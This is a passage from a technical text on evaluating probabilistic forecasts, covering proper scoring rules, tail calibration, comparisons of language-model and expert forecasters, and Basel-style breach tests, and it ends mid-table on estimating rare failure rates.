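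A system is *well calibrated* if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. To check this, a team collects all forecasts of about 70% and counts how many came true.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a system that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Its forecasts lack *sharpness*, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines as the concentration of the forecast distributions. For yes-or-no events, sharp forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so sharp forecasts can still be wrong. A good score has to reward both calibration and sharpness.

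### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for stating 100%, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. A model trained to minimize this penalty would learn to do the same.

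Under a *proper scoring rule*, nobody can expect to gain by stating anything other than what they believe. For a penalty $S$, Lerch and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}_G\, S(G, Y) \leq \mathbb{E}_G\, S(F, Y)$$

Here $G$ is the distribution the forecaster believes, $F$ is any other distribution they could state, and $Y$ is the outcome. The rule is *strictly* proper if only stating $G$ gives the forecaster the best expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Three such rules cover most needs.

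The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes the score proper. If the forecaster believes $q$ and states $p$, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% therefore has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they state 70%, compared with 0.30 if they state 100%.

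The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The 70% forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is for quantities such as a travel time. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $z$, and $y$ is the value observed, then

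$$CRPS(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \leq z\}\right)^2 dz$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{y \leq z\}$ is 1 if the observed value is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the trip be over within $z$ minutes?"

Suppose a forecast gives a trip a 60% chance of taking 30 minutes, a 30% chance of 40 and a 10% chance of 50, and the trip takes 50. The forecast probability that the trip had ended was 0.6 between 30 and 40 minutes and 0.9 between 40 and 50 minutes, but the trip was still under way. The CRPS is 10 × 0.6² + 10 × 0.9² = 11.7 minutes. A forecast of exactly 30 minutes would have scored 20, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

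### The price of a confident miss

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they penalize confident mistakes very differently. The table gives the penalty under each score when an event happens despite a low forecast.

| Forecast for an event that happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
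| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier penalty is nearly the same for a 1% forecast as for a 0.1% forecast, because it cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty rises by 2.3 each time the forecast falls by a factor of ten.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a lot for rare failures. Suppose a machine fails in 1% of cases and a system always puts the chance at 0.1%. Its average Brier score is 0.00998, while a system that correctly forecasts 1% scores 0.00990. The tenfold underestimate worsens the Brier score by less than 1%, but it worsens the logarithmic score by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070.

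A single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Teams usually prevent this by setting a floor on the probabilities. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses a floor of one in a million, which caps the penalty for a miss at 13.8. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's expected range, and acknowledges that AI systems are therefore not penalized for their worst ones. Anyone who reports a logarithmic score should also report the floor and how many forecasts hit it.

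### One score, two different faults

Two systems can have the same Brier score but need different repairs. In an invented test on 40 days, 20 of them rainy, a cautious system forecasts either a 70% or a 30% chance of rain, and an overconfident system forecasts either 90% or 10%.

| | Cautious system | Overconfident system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher forecast, and rainy days | 70% on 20 days, rain on 14 | 90% on 20 days, rain on 15 |
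| Lower forecast, and rainy days | 30% on 20 days, rain on 6 | 10% on 20 days, rain on 5 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The overconfident system's 90% forecasts get a penalty of 0.01 on each of 15 rainy days and 0.81 on each of 5 dry days. The penalties add up to 4.2, or 0.21 per day. The 10% forecasts give the same result.

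The three middle rows come from a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973. It groups the forecasts by the probability stated. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of probability $f_k$, the event happened in a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them, and $\bar{o}$ is the share over all $N$ cases:

$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

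Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days with different chances of rain, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

The overconfident system is better at telling wet days from dry ones, but its probabilities are too extreme. As the forecasts stand, the logarithmic score favours the cautious system, 0.61 to 0.65, because the overconfident one has ten confident misses. Replacing each of the overconfident system's 90% forecasts with 75% and each 10% with 25% would cut its Brier score to 0.1875 without changing the underlying model. The cautious system's probabilities are already right, so it can improve only with better inputs or a better model.

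Small groups make calibration look worse than it is. Even with perfect calibration, there is only about a 29% chance that exactly 18 of twenty 90% forecasts come true, and chance alone would produce an average reliability term of 0.9 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0045. The 0.0225 in the table is five times that, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical, so if a team groups 66% with 74%, the three terms no longer add up perfectly.

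### Skill against a reference

Is a Brier score of 0.05 good? If the event happens 5% of the time, a person who knows nothing else and always forecasts 5% will score 0.0475, which is better. A score means little without a *reference forecast* for the same cases. The *skill score* measures the improvement over it:

$$BSS = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{ref}}$$

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts worse than the reference have negative skill. Both systems in the rain example have a skill of 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16 against a constant forecast of 50%.

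The simplest reference forecast is how often the event happened in the past. For something that changes slowly, such as a river level, yesterday's value is usually harder to beat. When a team is deciding whether to replace its model, the reference should be the current one, run on the same cases.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the prices act as probabilities. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. On questions settled after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a reference forecast that always gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216. Relative to that reference, the models' skill was about 11–15%. The reference had a slight advantage because its share was calculated from the outcomes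 being tested. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the reference instead, the newer Opus 4.6 showed no improvement, scoring 0.009 worse on the same questions.

Tiwari and colleagues gave 4,974 questions to four openly available models, and the best scored 0.095. Its skill was −25%, because the reference, a recalibrated forecast from betting markets, human crowds or statistical models, scored 0.076. Both the questions and the reference differed from those used for Claude, so comparing 0.095 with Claude's 0.183 doesn't show which model forecasts better.

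A model with negative skill can still be useful. A team can use the forecast $g + \lambda(f - g)$, where $g$ is the reference forecast and $f$ is the model's, to move the reference part of the way towards the model. With the right $\lambda$, this lowers the expected Brier score as long as the model's disagreements with the reference are correlated with the reference's errors. Tiwari and colleagues fitted such weights using only questions that had already been settled at the time. Their combined forecast beat the reference by 3.35%, with a 95% range of 1.8% to 4.9%. The gain was similar on 1,173 later questions, but its range included zero.

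### How sure to be of a score

To find out whether a new model beats an old one, a team should score both on the same cases and average the differences in score. Hard cases tend to be hard for both models, so taking differences removes much of the variation caused by case difficulty. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of cases.

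Often they aren't independent. In Wong and colleagues' sepsis study, the median Michigan patient had 93 scores, and a model that misjudges a patient at noon will probably still misjudge that patient at 12:15. If each group has $m$ cases and errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ cases carry only as much information as

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 100 patients with 93 scores each and a correlation of 0.5. The 9,300 scores are worth 9,300/47, or about 198, and the honest range is almost seven times wider than the naive one.

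A team rarely knows $\rho$, but it can resample whole groups instead. It draws 100 patients at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and includes every score of each patient drawn. It recalculates the average difference, repeats this several thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. Tiwari and colleagues used a different calculation for the same purpose. They treated questions about the same event or data series as one cluster, which left 4,119 clusters.

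Resampling can't help if there is really only one group. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores on 16 races of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the market. All 16 races were part of one election, so a shift in national opinion that the polls missed could have helped or hurt one side's forecasts in many of them. One race was still undecided, and the opposite result in that race would have raised the forecasters' score to 0.108. Showing which source is better would take several elections.

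### Language models against expert forecasters

From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared AI systems with its professional forecasters, whom it selects for their track record. The systems, which it calls bots, typically search for news and then prompt one or more language models for a probability. Ten professionals and ten bots forecast the same 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 numerical and 9 multiple-choice. One of the 99 questions was about the average US gasoline price in April.

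Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the teams with a logarithmic score. For an event that happens, the score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{bots}}{p_{professionals}}\right)$$

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −1.25 if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 49.4% and the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 41% when the professionals gave it 50%.

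The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The range may be somewhat too narrow because its calculation treats the 99 questions as independent.

The next tournament gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the top ten bots, far too small a difference to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots now forecast about as well as experts on short-range questions about public events. Two close tournaments can't rule out a small lead for either side.

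The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached the same conclusion on a different benchmark. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. This comparison is less direct because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the new systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects objections, including that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound.

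The choice of reference matters here too. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse on those questions than the price itself. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. The top AI system and the superforecasters came close, so copying the price would have worked about as well as either.

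### Keeping the answers out

A language model may have read the answer to a question about the past, so its score may measure memory. Metaculus avoided this by asking about events that had not happened yet. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them, and opened each question to bots for only an hour and a half. It chose the bots for the team by their results on 227 other questions, so that lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions would not affect the choice.

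Tests on past questions offer weaker protection against answers appearing in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues used a question only if the model's training data ended at least 31 days before the forecast date, and they gave the models no search tool. They acknowledge that these precautions can't prove the training data contained no answers.

Li and colleagues used one dividing date, 30 June 2025, for all their models. By their own list, the training data of three of the four Claude models ended after that date, and Sonnet 4.6's ran to January 2026, so those models could have seen some of the answers. All four scored slightly better on the later questions than on those settled before 2025. If they had memorized answers, they would have scored worse on the later questions, unless those questions were easier.

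## Measuring errors in the tail

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court later convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Judging forecasters only by the disasters they missed ignores their false alarms. Someone who predicted an earthquake every week would get a perfect score if we checked only the weeks with earthquakes.

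### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma* and demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a signal $\mu$, which a forecaster can know, and unpredictable noise. Both are normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1/3 for the signal and 2/3 for the noise.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes |
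| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | $\mu$ | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Alarmist | $\mu + 2.5$ | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all cases the alarmist is by far the worst of the three, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the alarmist wins.

The largest 5% of outcomes are those above 1.64, and they average about 2.06. With these variances, the signal accounts for only a third of that average, and the rest is noise that happened to be positive. The perfect forecasts for these cases therefore average about 0.69, which is about 1.4 too low, while the alarmist's average 3.19, only about 1.1 too high.

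Scoring only the largest outcomes still favors the alarmist when forecasts are full probability distributions. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's CRPS, the penalty introduced earlier for such forecasts, is 0.46 and the alarmist's is 2.05. On the largest 5%, the alarmist's penalty is lower, at 0.79 against 0.96. If only outcomes above a threshold count, a forecaster does best by claiming that the outcome is certain to exceed it, so even a proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts.

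The dilemma is mild when outcomes are easy to predict, because then noise has little to do with which cases are extreme. It is worst for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions. Lerch and colleagues also compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model whose parameters could change over time had a better CRPS than a simpler one (0.292 against 0.330, where lower is better). On the weakest tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model scored slightly better. The same kind of selection made all four of their models look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is suspicious because forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead.

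Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, suspect that the dilemma explains some of AI models' poor results on record-breaking weather. An incident review can have the same problem. If a team collects every case in which its system caused serious harm and asks which version of the model would have raised an alarm, the version that raises the most alarms will look best.

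### Selecting by the forecast

Selecting cases by what the forecaster stated is safe. Among the cases where the perfect forecaster stated about 1, the outcomes average about 1, because the selection didn't depend on the noise, which averages out to zero. Where the alarmist stated about 3, the outcomes average about 0.5, so the bias is obvious.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a supermarket that forecasts how many of each item it will sell. Even if the forecasts are as good as possible, they look biased when the manager groups items by the number sold. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so the system seems to overestimate slow sellers. The day's best sellers tend to have sold more than forecast, so it seems to underestimate them. If the manager groups items by forecast instead, the apparent bias disappears. For example, items with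 a forecast of about five sell five on average.

A team worried about extreme cases can check every forecast that gave a high probability of disaster. This finds false alarms, but not disasters that the system gave a low probability. A score has to cover every case to include those disasters without favouring forecasters that exaggerate the risk.

### Threshold-weighted scores

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* covers every case but looks only at the part of each forecast that lies above a threshold $t$:

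$$twCRPS_t(F, y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \leq z\}\right)^2 dz$$

The only change from the ordinary CRPS is that the integral starts at $t$.

The trip in the earlier example has a 60% chance of lasting 30 minutes, a 30% chance of lasting 40 and a 10% chance of lasting 50. If the driver will miss a plane when the trip takes more than 40 minutes, then $t = 40$. In a hypothetical set of 100 such trips, 60 take 30 minutes, 30 take 40 and 10 take 50.

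An honest forecast gives each trip a 90% probability of ending by minute 40 and a 10% probability of ending at minute 50. Each of the ten late trips lasted ten minutes beyond minute 40, so its penalty is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The penalty for each of the other 90 trips is 10 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.1. The average penalty is (10 × 8.1 + 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.90.

A complacent forecast gives a 60% chance of 30 minutes and a 40% chance of 40 minutes, which rules out a late arrival. An alarmist forecast always gives 50 minutes.

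| Forecast | Weighted score, 10 late trips only | Weighted score, all 100 trips | Ordinary CRPS, all 100 trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 8.1 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| Complacent | 10 | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 9.00 | 15.0 |

The alarmist forecast gets a perfect score on the late trips but is penalized 10 on each of the other 90. The weighted score also makes complacency easier to detect, because the complacent forecast's penalty is 11% higher than the honest one's, compared with 3% under the ordinary CRPS.

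In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, weighting restored the correct order, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the alarmist. The first two scores are so close that it could take a lot of data to tell those forecasters apart.

With too few extreme cases, the weighted score can favour the complacent forecast. If the driver makes only 20 trips, there is a 12% chance that none is late. The complacent forecast then scores a perfect 0 and the honest one 0.1. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in samples of 100 cases from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted CRPS became less likely to favour the better forecast and more likely to favour one whose tail was too light.

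They also found that the ordinary logarithmic score was often at least as good as weighted scores at detecting the better forecast, even when the focus was on extremes. A team can use weighting to see which model does better in the region that matters to them, but weighting can't make up for a shortage of extreme cases.

### Tail calibration

A score can rank two models without showing what is wrong with either. To find errors in the tail, a team can check calibration there separately, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about extremes.

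Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split the question into how often extremes occur and how severe they are. Their formal definition concerns the limit as the threshold approaches the highest possible outcome. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, use a version with a fixed threshold, which a team can check directly. It has two conditions:

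$$P(Y > t) = \mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)]$$

$$Z = \frac{F(Y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)} \ \text{ is uniform on } [0,1] \text{ when } Y > t$$

The occurrence condition requires outcomes to exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply. The severity condition uses $Z$, the position of each extreme outcome within the part of the forecast above the threshold. If the forecasts are right, the values of $Z$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

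Suppose each of 1,000 daily forecasts gives a 2% chance of more than 50 mm of rain and a 0.2% chance of more than 80 mm. The 2% chances add up to 20 expected days above 50 mm, but 30 occur, so the *occurrence ratio* is 30/20 = 1.5. A day with exactly 80 mm has $Z$ = (0.998 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0.9. About 3 of the 30 days above 50 mm should have a $Z$ above 0.9. If 15 of them do, the forecast's tail is too light, meaning that it underestimates how much rain falls on those days.

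Allen and colleagues combine both checks in one plot. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, they count the extreme outcomes with $Z \leq u$ and divide by the number of extremes the forecasts implied:

$$\hat{R}_t(u) = \frac{\#\{i : y_i > t,\ Z_i \leq u\}}{\sum_{i}(1 - F_i(t))}$$

Good forecasts produce a curve close to the diagonal. The height of the curve at the right-hand edge is the occurrence ratio, so a curve that ends above 1 means extremes were more common than forecast. If the curve ends near 1, extremes were about as common as forecast, but they were more severe than forecast if the rest of the curve lies below the diagonal and less severe if it lies above.

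In the rain example, the curve is at 15/20 = 0.75 when $u$ is 0.9, where a perfectly calibrated forecast would be at 0.9, and then climbs steeply to 1.5. The gap at $u = 0.9$ looks modest because the extra rainy days partly hide the light tail, so it helps to plot occurrence and severity separately as well.

The severity check uses only the cases where something extreme happened, so relying on it alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who multiplied every probability of extreme rain by ten would pass the severity check, even though the occurrence ratio would be a tenth of what it should be.

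Allen and colleagues tested about 81,500 rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared two ways of turning the output of a physics-based model into probabilities, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a heavier tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, so a team that looked only at that score would have chosen it, but its tail was much too light. The plots for the generalized extreme value version stayed close to the diagonal.

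Formal tests were less clear-cut. They rejected the logistic version outright at thresholds of 10 and 15 mm. The heavier-tailed version failed the severity test at 5 mm but passed it easily at 15 mm, where its p-value for occurrence was 0.04. The tests assume that the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small.

Training a model to improve its tail calibration can make its overall calibration worse. Wessel and colleagues tested this on forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations. In the simplest of their three models, adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss improved tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS to the loss instead improved tail calibration by 45% and made overall calibration 14% worse, while the ordinary CRPS hardly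 changed.

### Weighting errors by their cost

A threshold is a crude way to say which errors matter. If a team knows what errors cost, it can use the costs directly.

Suppose a grid operator pays $50 for each megawatt of power it buys and does not need, and $5,000 for each megawatt it is short. Model C forecasts 10 megawatts too many in each of 1,000 hours. Model D does the same in 990 hours but forecasts 10 megawatts too few in the other ten. Both have a mean absolute error of 10 megawatts.

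| Measure | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute error | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Average cost per hour | $500 | $995 |
| Average cost in the worst 1% of hours | $500 | $50,000 |

The last row shows the expected shortfall. To calculate it, a team converts every error into a monetary cost and averages the highest 1% of those costs.

Averaging the worst 1% of each model's errors differs from scoring only the disasters, because each model has its own worst cases, which can include false alarms. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the theoretical average of the worst 1% of absolute errors is about 2.4 for the perfect forecaster and 4.7 for the alarmist.

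A more dangerous shortcut is to multiply each case's score by the severity of what happened. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance, and the team counts the score ten times if the storm comes and once if it doesn't. Under a formula given by Lerch and colleagues, the forecast that scores best on average is then 10 × 0.1 / (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 53%. A model trained on that score would learn to overstate the chance of a storm by a factor of about five.

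The costs should instead come from the decisions people make with the forecast, and should include the cost of preparing for storms that never arrive. If the user always picks the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast, then the average cost over all cases is a proper score. The average cost over the worst 1% of cases is not, because a forecaster may be able to reduce it by overstating every danger. It is better to report it alongside the overall average than in place of it.

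The worst-case average also varies widely from sample to sample when failures are rare. Model B's ten errors of 5,000 minutes among 100,000 forecasts gave it a worst-1% average of 50.5 minutes. If a team checks 10,000 of those forecasts at random, it has about a 37% chance of finding no failure and reporting 0.5, a 37% chance of finding one and reporting 50.5, and an 18% chance of finding two and reporting 100.5. A team that found no failures could not detect this instability by resampling, because every resample would also give 0.5.

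### What no score can measure

More data would fix that instability, but Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a score can't measure certain properties of the tail, however much data is available.

Statisticians call a property *elicitable* if, under some score, only its true value has the best expected result. The mean is elicitable because stating the true mean gives the lowest squared error on average. Percentiles are elicitable too.

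The largest possible loss is not. Suppose losses on calm days never exceed 10 and losses on storm days can reach 100. If a fraction $\lambda$ of days are stormy, the largest possible loss is 100 whether $\lambda$ is one half or one in a billion. Brehmer and Strokorb call a property a *max-functional* if its value for a mixture of two distributions is always the larger of their two values:

$$T\big((1-\lambda)\,G + \lambda\,H\big) = \max\{T(G),\; T(H)\}$$

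Here $G$ could be the distribution of losses on calm days and $H$ the distribution on storm days.

Another max-functional is the extreme value index for heavy-tailed distributions, which describes how slowly the probability of ever-larger outcomes shrinks.

Suppose some penalty did identify the largest possible loss. On storm days alone, the answer "100" must have a lower expected penalty than "10", and on calm days alone, "10" must have the lower one. For a mixture, the expected difference between the two penalties is the weighted average of the differences on the two kinds of day, so it changes linearly as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The expected penalties must therefore be equal at some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. But the right answer for that mixture is "100", which should have a strictly lower expected penalty than "10", so no such penalty can exist.

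Suppose the answer "100" scores 4 points better than "10" on storm days and 1 point worse on calm days. Their average scores are equal when 20% of days are stormy. If storms are rarer than that, "10" gets the better average score even though it is the wrong answer, and its lead grows as storms become rarer.

Asking for a whole distribution doesn't solve this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb also proved that, for any proper scoring rule, mixing a tiny amount of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one can produce an expected score as close as desired to the true distribution's. The true distribution may still have the best expected score, but by a margin too small to detect. Allen and colleagues showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't help.

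So nobody can use average scores to settle an argument about the worst thing a system could ever do, or about the exact shape of its tail beyond the data. The theorem doesn't rule out scoring forecasts of the 99th percentile or of the probability of passing a fixed threshold. Expected shortfall isn't elicitable alone, but Brehmer and Strokorb cite an earlier proof that it can be scored jointly with the percentile where the tail begins. Any statement about losses larger than those in the records requires extrapolation, and therefore assumptions.

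### Counting breaches

Banks check a percentile forecast by counting how often the outcome goes beyond it. Each day, a bank forecasts its *value-at-risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is a *breach*. Over 250 trading days, a sound model should have 2.5 breaches on average.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* defines three zones for the number of breaches in those 250 days. A bank with 0 to 4 breaches is in the green zone, and the multiplier used to set its capital stays at 1.50. A bank with 5 to 9 is in the amber zone, and its supervisor raises the multiplier to between 1.70 and 1.92. A bank with 10 or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the model.

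How often will this treat a sound model as suspect? If breaches are independent, the number of them follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least five is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{250-k} = 10.8\%$$

The same calculation gives the chance that a bad model passes. If losses exceed a model's forecast on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 43.9% chance of four or fewer breaches. The table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

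| True breach rate | Expected breaches | Green | Amber | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.7% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

With only 250 days, no single cut-off keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the Committee uses three zones. A longer record helps. With 1,000 days and a cut-off of 16 breaches, a sound model would fail about 5% of the time, and a model with twice the proper breach rate would pass about 15% of the time.

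Two of the Committee's rules would be useful outside banking. If a bank can't calculate the forecast or the outcome for some day, that day counts as a breach, so the bank can't lower its count by losing records. The bank also has to count breaches twice, once with its actual profits and losses and once with those it would have had if it had left the previous day's positions alone, and use the higher count. Without the second count, traders' reactions during the day could hide a bad forecast, much as antibiotics can make a correct forecast of sepsis look wrong.

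The method works for any system that forecasts a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of parcels should arrive. But neither the percentile nor the count of breaches measures how large each breach is.

### Breaches that cluster

A count of breaches also doesn't show their timing. Four breaches spread over a year would be unremarkable, but four on consecutive days suggest that the model did not adjust when conditions changed. They could also ruin a bank that might have survived them if they had been spread out.

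The economist Peter Christoffersen published a standard test for this in 1998. It compares the chance of a breach on the day after a breach with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of times an ordinary day came before a breach, $n_{11}$ the number of times one breach followed another, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{10}$ the corresponding counts of ordinary days. Then

$$\pi_{01} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}, \qquad \pi_{11} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{n_{01}+n_{11}}{n_{00}+n_{01}+n_{10}+n_{11}}$$

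$$LR = 2 \ln \frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\, \pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\, (1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\, \pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\, \pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

If yesterday's result makes no difference, $LR$ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in long records.

Suppose a bank has four breaches in 250 days, on consecutive days in the middle of the year. Of the 249 pairs of consecutive days, 244 contain no breach, one is an ordinary day followed by a breach, three are two breaches and one is a breach followed by an ordinary day. Breaches therefore follow 0.4% of ordinary days and 75% of breaches. $LR$ is about 23.5, so the model clearly fails, although its four breaches put it in the green zone.

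The limit of 3.84 is only approximate with so few breaches, so a team can instead calculate the probability directly. If four breaches fell at random among 250 days, the chance that at least two would fall on consecutive days is about 4.7%. The test also compares each day only with the day before, so it would miss breaches that came every other day for two weeks. If breaches do cluster, the probabilities in the table of zones are wrong, because they assume that breaches are independent.

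### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mostly on how many extreme cases a team has and whether it knows how much harm errors cause. The relative uncertainty of a count of $n$ independent extreme cases is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10% for 100 cases, 32% for ten and 50% for four. A cluster of related failures should count as one case. The boundaries in this table are rough.

| Independent extreme cases | Costs known | Only a critical threshold known |
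| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 or more | Average cost, with the average of the worst 1% beside it | Threshold-weighted score to compare models, tail calibration plot to find the fault |
| 10 to 100 | Average cost, with a list of the largest losses | Occurrence ratio or breach count, and a test for clustering |
| Fewer than 10 | Ordinary logarithmic score to compare models, and the cost of each failure listed separately | Ordinary logarithmic score, and the same checks at a lower threshold |

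Lowering the threshold produces more cases, but the added cases may have different causes from the disasters. Google's earthquake system, for example, did well on thousands of small earthquakes because ten seconds of data were enough for earthquakes of that size.

The team should fix the threshold and the costs before it sees the outcomes, for the same reason it fixes the resolution rule in advance. Otherwise, it could set the threshold just above its own model's worst failure.

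## Estimating failure rates too low to see in testing

All the measures in the previous section require observed failures, and before a release a team often has none. For example, it might run 1,000 test cases, see every one pass, and still have to decide whether the system is safe for millions of people to use.

### What a clean test proves

If each case fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ cases all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

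$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up from 2.996. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
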